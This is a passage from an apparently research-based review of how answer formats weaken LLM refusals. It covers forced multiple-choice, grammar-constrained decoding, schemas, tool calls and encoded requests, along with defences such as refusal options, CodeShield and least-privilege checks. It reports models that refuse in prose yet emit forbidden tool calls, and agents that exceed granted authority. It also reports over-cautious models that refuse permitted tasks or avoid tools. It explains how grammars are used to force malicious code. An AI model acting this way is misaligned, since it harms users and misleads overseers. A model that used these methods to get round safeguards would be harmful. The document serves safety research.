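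The demand for reasons seems to have mattered little for GPT-4o. Compliance was 30.0% when the model was told to give only its choice, and 21.7% when it was asked for a choice with no restriction on the rest of the answer. Restricting the answer may therefore have had some effect of its own, as it did when Epifantsev and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to reply with a single letter.

Two other checks help to show what the models were doing:

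- **Shuffled options:** Among the questions where GPT-4o complied both before and after the options were shuffled, it chose the same option 66.7% of the time. Chance would give 25%. It was mostly responding to what the options said, not to their position.
- **Harmless options:** The researchers kept the harmful questions but replaced all four options with harmless ones. Across four models and both languages, the strict measure fell from between 26.7% and 71.0% to at most 2.0%.

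The researchers take the second result as evidence that completing a multiple-choice task doesn't by itself explain the harm. That is true, but a low score was almost guaranteed because a harmless option gives a model little harmful content to defend. The models still usually picked an option even though the question was harmful, which may be more informative. This is consistent with the idea that they were looking for the best fit, but choosing a harmless option may also be a sensible way to handle a bad question.

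Models also tend to choose an option when the request is harmless. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues gave models arithmetic, specialist and medical questions with no valid answer among the options. Post-trained models often chose an invalid option. Base models were better at declining, especially larger ones. Training a model to be helpful may therefore strengthen this tendency.

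Newer models also respond differently to open and multiple-choice questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared the two formats on the same items, using five models. Open questions raised the safety score by 16.2 points on a test of social bias, 19.6 on a test of flattery and 5.7 on a test of truthfulness. On the open version of the bias test, models usually said that the information given was not enough to settle the question. None of these tests involved harmful requests, so they show that format matters more widely, but not that it weakens refusal in these models.

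Epifantsev and colleagues looked for the competition inside Llama-3.1-8B. They computed a *refusal direction*, the difference between the model's average internal state on prompts it refused and on prompts it answered. They measured how closely the model's internal state on each hazardous question aligned with that direction, from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (perfect alignment). For questions the model mostly refused in open form, alignment was about 0.11 to 0.12 in that form and 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03.

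They also switched off the ten attention heads that most promoted the answer letters. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. The probability of opening with a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while switching off random heads had almost no effect. This is direct evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the effect was small and did not appear in Qwen3-8B. The questions also tested knowledge and had one correct answer, unlike those Chen and colleagues wrote.

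The main experiment can't confirm this explanation, though it is plausible. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their formats differ in how firmly they ask for a choice and how much further detail they demand, so no change from one format to the next isolates a single cause. They also tested only how-to requests, always with four harmful options. The forced choice is also a different request from the open question, since the user already has four ideas and wants to know which is best.

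### Giving the model a way to refuse

If the problem is the lack of an option to refuse, the obvious fix is to add one. Chen and colleagues gave the English questions a fifth option, which let the model decline to answer. The table shows compliance when the prompt asked the model to choose an option and give reasons.

| Model | No refusal option | With refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
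| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

Adding a refusal option removed most of the problem for five of the six models. They usually chose it, so their training to refuse was evidently still there. Llama-3.1-8B chose it only 2.0% of the time. It refused in its own words on 33.3% of the questions and complied with the rest, so it was hardly safer than before.

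Software that uses models to fill in forms or sort content could include a similar choice, such as "unsafe" or "send to a person". A related idea seems to work for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that explicitly allowing agents to quit made them substantially safer with little loss of helpfulness. Most of the agents had a strong tendency to act and needed specific instructions to overcome it.

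The other simple fix was a safety preamble, a general instruction to put safety and ethics first. It reduced GPT-4o's compliance from 34.3% to 1.3%, the same rate as with the refusal option. The paper reports this result only for GPT-4o, and it doesn't report whether either fix made models decline harmless multiple-choice questions.

That omission matters because an instruction can make a model refuse more without making it any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two using a measure from signal detection theory:

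$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, $F$ is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and $z$ converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a $d'$ of about 2.12. If an instruction raises these figures to 90% and 20%, the model refuses more often, but $d'$ is unchanged because the model is no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

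Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with many different standing instructions and found that the instructions mostly changed how often the models refused, rather than how well they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. More explicit instructions increased refusals, but $d'$, which measures that ability to distinguish, stayed between 2.35 and 2.41 on average. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, though with no more than 30 requests each.

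Some instructions may do better at helping models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the study by Meguimtsop and Acuna, telling models to check for misconduct before responding raised $d'$ from about 1.6 to 2.3, when the most covert requests are counted as harmful and the legitimate ones as harmless. Nobody has made this comparison for forced-choice questions.

The refusal option hardly helped Llama-3.1-8B, so Chen and colleagues tried further training. When they trained it only on harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals, it began refusing harmless ones too. They then used 210 harmful questions with refusals and 210 harmless questions in the same format. On 60 new harmful questions in Chinese, compliance fell from 65.0% to zero. The model refused none of 60 new harmless questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 86.7% to 93.3%.

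The harmless examples seem to have taught the model to respond to a question's content instead of its format. But the training and test questions all had the same format, so the result doesn't show whether the model would refuse when a prompt restricts its answer in some other way. With only 60 test questions, a score of zero is also consistent with a true compliance rate of up to about 5%.

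## Code grammars and schemas that leave no room for a refusal

The models that Chen and colleagues tested could always refuse in free-form text. Constrained decoding can prevent this because the generation software blocks every token that would break the required format.

### How software enforces a format

Developers enforce formats because programs can't easily read prose. A recipe app that needs a cooking time in minutes can't use "about half an hour, depending on your oven". Google's *Structured outputs* recommends enforced formats for pulling names and dates out of text, sorting text into categories and preparing inputs for tools.

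The developer supplies either a schema (a machine-readable description of the fields and values an answer must contain) or a *grammar* (a set of rules for valid text). The software converts a schema into a grammar before it generates anything. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer modes that work this way, though accuracy can fall when the schema is complicated. Developers can also write their own grammar for the text a model passes to a tool, according to OpenAI's *Function calling*.

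The software repeats the same steps for every token:

1. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, as usual.
2. The software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer, given the answer so far.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, then picks a token.

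In symbols, if $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $V_G$ is the set of tokens that the grammar $G$ allows next, the new probability of an allowed token $v$ is

$$P_G(v\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{P(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_{w\in V_G}P(w\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

and every other token has a probability of zero.

Masking leaves the model and the prompt unchanged. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes it as a guarantee about what the software can output, not about what the model tends to output. However, commercial products can combine masking with a format demand. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that Claude automatically receives an extra instruction describing the expected format, so a test on such a product measures the combined effect of the masking and the instruction.

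### What happens to the probability of a refusal

Suppose a model receives a request for malicious code. It refuses with a probability of 97%, writes harmful code with a probability of 2% and writes harmless code with a probability of 1%. If the software allows only code, the refusal drops to zero and the probability of harmful code becomes

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.01}\approx 0.67$$

The model was always twice as likely to write harmful code as harmless code, but this had little effect while refusals took up nearly all the probability.

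Training the model to refuse more often wouldn't necessarily help. If refusals rose to 99.7%, with 0.2% for harmful code and 0.1% for harmless code, the model would still write harmful code 67% of the time under the code grammar. Training would have to change the ratio of harmful to harmless code, which ordinary refusal tests don't measure.

This calculation compares whole answers, but real systems mask one token at a time, and the results can be very different. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes five digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The grammar allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. Comparing whole answers would give each one a probability of 1/17. With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, and the grammar then allows only zeros, so 00000 comes up half the time.

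The difference arises because the mask checks only whether a token *can* lead to a valid answer. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) points out that the exact calculation would also weight each token by how likely the model is to complete a valid answer after it.

With code, the error could go in either direction. "I" is a valid variable name in Python, so a mask might let the model write "I" and then block "cannot". The model would then have to continue from "I" in code, and we can't predict from the 67% figure what it would write.

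### Malicious requests under an ordinary Python grammar

Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, tested how much this matters in practice. They took 182 requests for malicious code from the RMCBench benchmark and 320 from MalwareBench, leaving out any that already contained a jailbreak. Ten models answered each request twice, once freely and once with a standard Python grammar enforced. The grammar had no harmful content and the researchers didn't reword the requests, so the comparison isolates the effect of the format better than most of the earlier experiments did.

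A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored each answer in two ways. The ASR counts answers with harmful content. The "malicious rate" counts only code that does what the request asked for. The table averages the percentages that Zhang, Lu and Li report for the two benchmarks.

| Model | ASR, free answer | ASR, Python only | Malicious rate, free answer | Malicious rate, Python only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
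| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.4 | 83.1 | 22.0 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 61.0 | 92.2 | 42.5 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.9 | 84.3 | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 58.9 | 82.8 | 39.7 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.5 | 66.7 | 35.2 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5 | 32.0 | 52.8 | 15.0 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.3 | 52.8 | 14.4 | 30.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.9 | 65.5 | 7.5 | 26.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 19.6 | 82.5 | 8.2 | 45.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3 | 83.4 | 10.1 | 49.6 |

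The ASR rose for every model, by an average of 36 percentage points. The average rise was 27 points for the five models the researchers ran on their own machines (at the top) and 45 points for the five they reached through commercial services (at the bottom). Several of the local models had already complied with more than half of the requests when answering freely, so their ASR had less room to rise.

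The malicious rate rose less, by about 22 points on average, and it fell slightly for Llama 3. Some of the code that the judge labeled harmful evidently didn't do what the user wanted, so usable help increased by less than the ASR suggests.

In a sample of 100 answers, the judge agreed with human labels on 87% for the ASR and 85% for the malicious rate. Random errors of that size couldn't produce a 36-point rise. But every answer under the grammar is code, so some of the rise could come from the judge being more likely to label code as harmful than prose. A single agreement figure wouldn't reveal that bias.

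The researchers also tried C++ and Java grammars on two of the Qwen models, and both raised the ASR. All the requests were for malicious code, so the experiment doesn't show how a code grammar would affect responses to requests for other kinds of harm. It also didn't include any of Anthropic's or Google's models.

### Had the models learned to refuse only in prose?

Zhang, Lu and Li blame safety training that teaches refusal almost exclusively in natural language, on the assumption that a model can always reply in prose. A code grammar prevents this, so the model has to produce a kind of answer for which it never learned any safe behaviour. This resembles the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described in 2023, except that the gap in training concerns the form of the answer instead of the request.

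A Python grammar does leave some room for a refusal. A model could use a comment, which the computer ignores, to explain why it won't help, or it could write a program that does nothing. The models often wrote harmful code anyway, which supports the diagnosis, because a safe answer was possible and they had not learned to give it.

To test the diagnosis more directly, the researchers gave three models extra safety training of the usual kind, which favoured prose refusals over harmful code. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this cut the ASR from 28.4% to 5.4% when the model could answer freely, but only from 83.1% to 77.4% under the Python grammar. As in the toy example, training the model to refuse helped little when the grammar prevented refusals.

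The other two models fit the diagnosis less well. The same training lowered the ASR under the grammar from 84.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 66.7% to 46.6% for Llama 3 8B. Training a model to prefer a refusal to harmful code also makes that code less likely, and some of this effect evidently remains when the grammar rules out a refusal. The phrase "exclusively" in natural language is therefore too strong for these two models, though both still complied with nearly half of the requests.

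### Teaching a fallback in code

The researchers' repair, CodeShield, trains a model to write harmless code when it can't refuse in words. They call this *honeypot code*. It consists of ordinary programming examples drawn at random from a public collection, with no connection to the harmful request. The training teaches an order of preference:

$$\text{refusal in words}\ \succ\ \text{honeypot code}\ \succ\ \text{harmful code}$$

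The model should refuse when it can write prose and fall back on honeypot code when the grammar rules prose out. In the toy example, preferring harmless code to harmful code would change the 2:1 ratio of harmful to harmless code that masking exposed. If the model gave 97% to a refusal, 2.9% to harmless code and 0.1% to harmful code before masking, the probability of harmful code under the grammar would be about 3% instead of 67%.

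CodeShield uses a standard method called direct preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same request. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a worse answer $y^-$, training minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $P_\theta$ is the model in training, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ again turns log-odds into a probability, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the frozen copy, and the worse answer less likely.

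The training set had 2,000 harmful requests. Each came with five honeypot examples, a refusal, and a piece of harmful code that the model had written under the grammar. Every honeypot example appeared in two pairs, ranked below the refusal in one and above the harmful code in the other. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve the model's skill.

The model is taught with five random examples per request, rather than one safe reply such as a comment that declines or an empty program, because the person sending the request may also control the grammar and can forbid a reply that always looks the same. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini already gave such a reply often, a placeholder statement that does nothing. When the researchers altered the grammar to exclude that statement, GPT-5's ASR on RMCBench rose from 55.5% to 70.3%. Honeypot code varies in structure, and a grammar that excluded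 most of its structures would also exclude many that malicious programs need.

The table shows the ASR in Zhang, Lu and Li's tests of the repair, again averaged over the two benchmarks. "Refusals only" means the extra safety training without honeypot code.

| Model | Training | Free answer | Python only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None added | 28.4% | 83.1% |
| | Refusals only | 5.4% | 77.4% |
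| | CodeShield | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 71.9% | 84.3% |
| | Refusals only | 34.3% | 45.5% |
| | CodeShield | 22.6% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | None added | 54.5% | 66.7% |
| | Refusals only | 9.5% | 46.6% |
| | CodeShield | 4.8% | 7.9% |

CodeShield made all three models far safer when the grammar confined them to code. Qwen2.5-7B was even safer under the grammar than when answering freely, so it seems to have learned the fallback better than the refusal that the fallback was meant to replace.

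The researchers also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and had another model revise the grammar for up to ten rounds. The highest ASR on either benchmark was 12.6%, for Qwen2.5-7B. This probably understates the risk, because only the answer from the last round counted, and a real attacker could keep the best answer from any round.

The effect on ordinary coding was mixed. On two standard sets of programming tasks, the average share that the model solved on its first attempt changed as follows:

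- **Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:** from 68.6% to 66.9%
- **Qwen2.5-7B:** from 49.3% to 51.5%
- **Llama 3 8B:** from 53.7% to 46.9%

The researchers call the drop in performance acceptable, but Llama 3 lost the ability to solve about an eighth of the tasks it could solve before, which many developers might not accept. Honeypot code probably didn't cause the drop, since training on refusals alone left Llama 3 at 45.2%.

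These programming tasks can't show how often CodeShield gives honeypot code to someone, such as a security tester, whose legitimate request looks malicious. That mistake could be more annoying than an ordinary refusal, because the user would receive a valid but unrelated program with no explanation.

### Schemas and Cisco's test

A schema often leaves more room for a refusal than a code grammar does. If one field accepts any text, the model can write "I can't help with that" in it and still produce valid data. It can't do this when the schema restricts what each field may contain.

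Soon after OpenAI launched its Structured Outputs feature in August 2024, Cisco tested constrained fields with requests from SORRY-Bench. The attack success rate (ASR) was 52.89% with constrained fields, compared with 12.44% for ordinary calls to the model and 15.78% for function calling, in which the model fills in the inputs of a software function.

The small difference between ordinary calls and function calling suggests that structure alone had little effect and that the particular constraints mattered much more. Refusals fell 29 points, from 59.6% to 30.2%, while the ASR rose 40 points, so some of the increase must have come from requests that had previously received a harmless answer rather than a refusal.

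Cisco sells AI security products, and its post ends by advertising one. The post also omits the model version, the number of requests and the method of judging, so its result is much weaker evidence than the experiment with code grammars. The effect was in the same direction in both.

Schemas can themselves carry harmful content, so a safeguard needs to check the schema as well as the prompt.

### Refusal signals outside the schema

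Providers can also let a refusal bypass the format altogether. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* explains that the company added a separate refusal field to its API responses when it launched the feature. The model can still decline an unsafe request, and the developer's program can detect this without interpreting the text. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* explains that the field is separate because a refusal won't necessarily follow the developer's schema.

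Anthropic similarly lets a refusal message take precedence over the schema. The response then has "refusal" as its stop reason, and the output may not match the requested format. The grammar also doesn't apply to any thinking Claude writes before its answer, so the model can consider a request in ordinary prose even when its final answer must follow the schema.

On many current Claude models, the refusal can come from a separate safety classifier. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the classifier can stop a response before it starts or partway through, and developers should discard any partial text. The response usually names a policy area, such as cyber or biological harm. The classifier doesn't need the model to write a refusal, so a mask on the model's answer can't stop the classifier from acting.

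Google also reports its content filtering outside the answer. Its *GenerateContentResponse* lists one field for problems with the prompt and another for the reason each answer ended.

These documents describe how the interfaces should behave, but a way to signal refusal helps only if the model uses it. The feature Cisco tested included OpenAI's refusal field, and the attack success rate still exceeded 50%. Llama-3.1-8B almost never chose the refusal option that Chen and colleagues added to their questions.

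Developers also need to check for refusals, because a program that doesn't may crash when the expected data is missing or treat a partial answer as complete. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to fit the schema, even when the input is unrelated, and may invent values to do so. It suggests telling the model to return empty fields or a set sentence in such cases. A schema could similarly allow the model to refuse harmful requests by accepting either the requested record or a short record containing a refusal.

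None of this protects an open model that people run on their own machines, because whoever runs the software controls both the grammar and any refusal signal. Protection has to come from the model's training, which is why Zhang, Lu and Li designed CodeShield to work without filters.

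## Requests refused in chat but carried out as tool calls

Developers connect a model to other software by giving the model a list of *tools*, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured output called a *tool call*, such as `set_timer(minutes=10)`. The software runs the call and usually adds the result to the prompt so that the model can continue.

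A tool call is text the model writes, but software can run it before anyone reads it. An answer can contain both prose and a call, and a refusal in the prose doesn't stop the call from running. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemma 3 27B declined to open a restricted file but offered to demonstrate how it would do so. It then said it had only simulated the call, but the answer contained the call with all its inputs filled in, and a program that looks only for calls would have run it.

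### The same request with and without tools

Gupta and colleagues tested whether models that refuse a request in chat also refuse it when they have the tools to carry it out. Their 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and half of them are harmful. The prompts are grouped into matched triples, 384 of them harmful. Each triple has one prompt in plain chat, one with tools and ordinary wording, and one with tools and wording that pressures the model.

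Each domain has five tools, such as one that looks up a patient's record and one that changes a grade. Each tool has one rule that defines a forbidden action, making 20 rules in all. A call might break a rule by requesting protected data, lacking an approval or naming an unapproved recipient. The rules check the call itself, so no judge has to interpret it. They flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of the runs on harmless requests, depending on the model, which is a rough estimate of the false alarm rate.

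The main measure is *conditioned divergence*, the share of requests refused in chat whose tool version produced an unsafe call:

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{requests refused in chat with an unsafe call in the tool version}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests in chat. When given tools, it makes unsafe calls on 15 of those 60 and on 20 of the other 40. The conditioned divergence is 15/60, or 25%. The other 20 unsafe calls don't count because the model had not refused those requests in chat.

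The table shows Gupta and colleagues' results for five open models from 2024 and 2025, tested with the ordinary tool wording. The last three columns break down the conditioned divergence by the kind of standing instructions the model received.

| Model | Refused in chat | Conditioned divergence | Neutral instructions | Safety reminder | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
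| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Safety reminders helped every model, though Mistral only slightly. Pressuring wording had less effect than the tools themselves. Pressuring wording raised the divergence from 52% to 66% for Qwen and from 29% to 35% for Mistral, but didn't raise it for the other three models.

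A low divergence may not mean a model has good judgement. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called a tool for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so it seems reluctant to use tools in general.

A refusal in chat predicts somewhat safer tool calls. The published rates imply that Llama made unsafe calls on about 48% of the requests it had not refused in chat, compared with 23% of those it had refused. Qwen's rates were much closer, at about 62% and 52% respectively.

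### Is it the tools or the wording?

The prompts in a triple make the same request in different words. The chat version never mentions tools, while the tool versions name a specific one to use. Naming a tool could make a model more likely to comply, much as a format demand can. A model without tools also can't open a patient's record, so some chat refusals may partly reflect that inability. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the wording and tool access together.

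Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated the two more carefully in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, and kept the text of each request the same while varying the surrounding instructions and the tools in steps. They tested eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The averages below are calculated from their published rates.

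| Condition | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Chat without tools | 92% |
| Instructions written for an agent, but no tools | 94% |
| Tools visible, with an instruction to answer in prose | 77% |
| Tools visible, with an instruction to carry out the request | 53% |

Making the tools visible lowered refusal in all eight models, even with instructions to answer in prose, so naming a tool in the request can't be the whole explanation. The full change in refusal ranged from 16 points for Gemma 4 12B to 84 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

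However, the scoring method also changed with the conditions. A judge model assessed the answers in the first two rows, and a program checked for the harmful call in the last two. That change could explain some of the drop. But a program that checks only for calls would miss harmful help given in prose, which would make the drop look smaller.

### Refusing in words while making the call

The earlier study *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of February 2026 in 17,420 runs across six regulated domains. It compares a model's text with its tool calls in a single run, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as a comparison of chat with tool use. A run counts towards the "GAP" if the model attempted a forbidden tool call and refused the request in its final text without revealing private data there.

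With instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs but still attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 7%. When the instructions stressed safety, the rates ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2.

Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text that came after the last tool call, so the 79% shouldn't be read as the share of refusals that were insincere. A model might have looked up a record, recognized the problem and then withheld what it found. The lookup would still have been forbidden, but the refusal would have protected the data. Most of the scenarios also used known jailbreak techniques, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

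Half of the prompts in this study named the tools and half described only the goal. Naming the tools made a statistically significant difference only for GPT-5.2, which avoided forbidden calls 10 points less often when the prompt named them.

With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead came mainly from avoiding tools rather than from better judgement.

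That conclusion is too strong. Making no tool call is often the right response to a harmful request, so counting only the runs with a call leaves out many of Claude's correct decisions. To tell whether Claude was judging the requests or just being cautious with tools, we would also need to know how often it avoided tools when the request was legitimate.

### The refusal direction

To find out what changes inside a model, Gupta and colleagues used a method from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. As in the multiple-choice tests by Epifantsev and colleagues, the refusal direction is a difference between average internal states, but here it comes from harmful and harmless prompts:

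$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

For a prompt with internal state $x$, the *refusal activation* measures how far the state extends along that direction:

$$a=x\cdot\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

Suppose the state had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The direction would be (4, 0), and a new prompt with the state (3, 7) would have a refusal activation of 3.

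Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models. Removing this direction from a model's internal state made it refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding the direction made models refuse harmless ones, including one for the health benefits of yoga.

Gupta and colleagues measured the activation just before the model began its answer. The average was lower with tools present in four of the five models, all except Llama. Lower activation also predicted unsafe calls in every model, with AUCs from 0.76 to 0.86. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe run has a lower activation than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

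The researchers then reset the activation in each tool run to its value on the matching chat prompt. If the drop had caused the unsafe calls, most of them should have disappeared. Only 13% did for Llama, 20% for Mistral, 24% for Qwen and 34% for Command R. The figure for Gemma was 90%, but that model had made few unsafe calls before the reset. In all five models, when an unsafe call disappeared, the model usually made no call at all.

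Making no call is a good outcome on a harmful request, but strengthening the refusal direction also discourages legitimate calls. At the highest strength that still left Qwen coherent, unsafe calls fell from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but tool use on harmless requests fell from 66% to 48%. A gentler adjustment worked better for Mistral, cutting unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use. No setting removed nearly all the unsafe calls without doing serious damage.

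There are several reasons not to treat this as a decisive test of what causes the unsafe calls:

- Removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often instead of less, so it may not control refusal in those models.
- The method compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, not refused prompts with answered ones. The two comparisons gave fairly similar directions in these five models, but *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that harm and refusal were nearly unrelated directions in OpenAI's gpt-oss.
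- A model may have several refusal directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used 11, each of which reliably produced refusals but in a different style.

The drop in activation might not be specific to harm either. Rodríguez and colleagues found that adding tools moved a model's internal state along the harm direction, but no more than along random directions. The models still represented harm, and a direction computed from chat prompts separated harmful from harmless tool prompts with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91.

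In chat, the models usually refused even the requests that registered as least harmful, but with tools they tended to refuse only when the internal signal of harm was considerably stronger. A higher threshold for refusal seems to explain this difference better than a weakened signal does, although it doesn't tell us why the threshold moved.

### Can training make actions safe?

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training has mostly targeted text, an explanation similar to the one for models that refuse in prose but not in code. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that also training models on tool calls cannot solve the problem.

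They say that harmful text is harmful because of its content, so a model can learn to recognize it. Whether an action is harmful can depend on what the user allowed. If someone asks an agent to delete one blurry photo and it uses a tool that empties the album, the call contains no offensive words. It is wrong because the authority it uses, $\text{auth}(a)$, goes beyond the authority the user granted, $A$. A safe action must satisfy

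$$\text{auth}(a)\subseteq A$$

A test that records only whether the model refused or complied would miss this failure, since the agent did delete the photo. Li and Zhao add that the model is often not given $A$, so training could not teach it to stay within the limit. They want separate software to check every call and allow only the access the task needs, a principle known as *least privilege*.

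They also cite evidence that training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in retrieved text can backfire. One model trained this way carried out an account deletion that the version without this training had refused. Models with such training also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the model without it.

There is a strong case for enforcing limits outside the model. Cartagena and Teixeira tested software that blocked forbidden calls and removed private data from tool results. With neutral instructions, it cut leaks by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, so the protection didn't depend on the models behaving better. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that layers of outside controls cut the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7%.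 The rate was 30.8% without the operating-system sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach.

The claim that training *can't* work is much weaker, because models often fail even when the relevant limit is explicit. Many of the harmful prompts from Gupta and colleagues openly asked the model to get around an approval or access rule. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026), the instructions limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting payments to avoid the limit. Llama 3.1 70B still broke the rules, or tried to, in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. Training might fix this kind of failure, because the models had the information they needed and didn't act on it.

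Some changes to the model's instructions or training have helped. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a refusal tool and a prompt for optional safety checks, without further training. Refusal of harmful agent tasks rose from 0% to over 90% for both models. The harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.31 to 0.07 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.11 to 0.06 for GPT-5, which had done little harm even without refusing. GPT-4o also began refusing 19% of harmless tasks, and GPT-5 began refusing 24%.

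Training open models to use the same checks halved the harm score of Qwen2.5-7B. Phi-4, which had been refusing too many harmless tasks, became more useful but somewhat less safe.

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests the disagreement most directly, using versions of the same task that differ in how risky they look and whether they are allowed. GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only react to suspicious wording. But it completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky, so much of its safety may come from general caution.

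Yang and colleagues then trained a second model to correct an agent's reasoning before each action. Across ten systems, average completion of permitted tasks that looked risky rose by 18 points, and average safety on forbidden tasks that looked routine rose by 5. GPT-5.5's completion rate doubled to 57.8% and its safety on the forbidden tasks did not fall, but its safety across all tasks fell by 4 points. Training can evidently improve an agent's judgement about permission, at least when the evidence is available during the task. The experiment used simulated tools and model judges, so the gains may differ in real systems.

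Training can also make agents more cautious about using their access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training agents to prefer tools with limited access and to use those with greater access only as a last resort. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a method for training agents to ask the user before taking a sensitive action.

Training may never be reliable enough to replace a hard limit on what an agent can do, especially when a mistake can't be undone. But a permission check doesn't catch harmful uses of permitted actions. If someone authorized to send messages from a company account asks an agent to harass a colleague, the check would allow every call. Stopping that request still depends on a model or another safeguard recognizing the harm.

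## Encoded and disguised requests

A safeguard can recognize harm only in text it can interpret. The poems and misconduct requests described earlier used readable words to hide their purpose, but a person can also disguise the text itself. In 2023, Wei and colleagues got GPT-4 to comply with about a third of harmful requests by encoding both the request and the answer. Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects, because small models tend to misread disguised requests and frontier models usually refuse them.

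### What a disguise changes

Disguises differ in which part of the text they change:

- **Characters:** The words stay the same, but digits replace some letters, lookalike letters from another alphabet replace familiar ones, or the whole text is in a cipher or computer encoding. Text art, which draws letters out of symbols, also belongs here.
- **Words:** Synonyms or vague expressions replace the words most likely to trigger a refusal.
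- **Language:** The request is in a language that the model rarely saw in training, or in a familiar language with an unusual script.
- **Arrangement:** The request sits inside other material, such as a JSON record, or its parts appear in different places.

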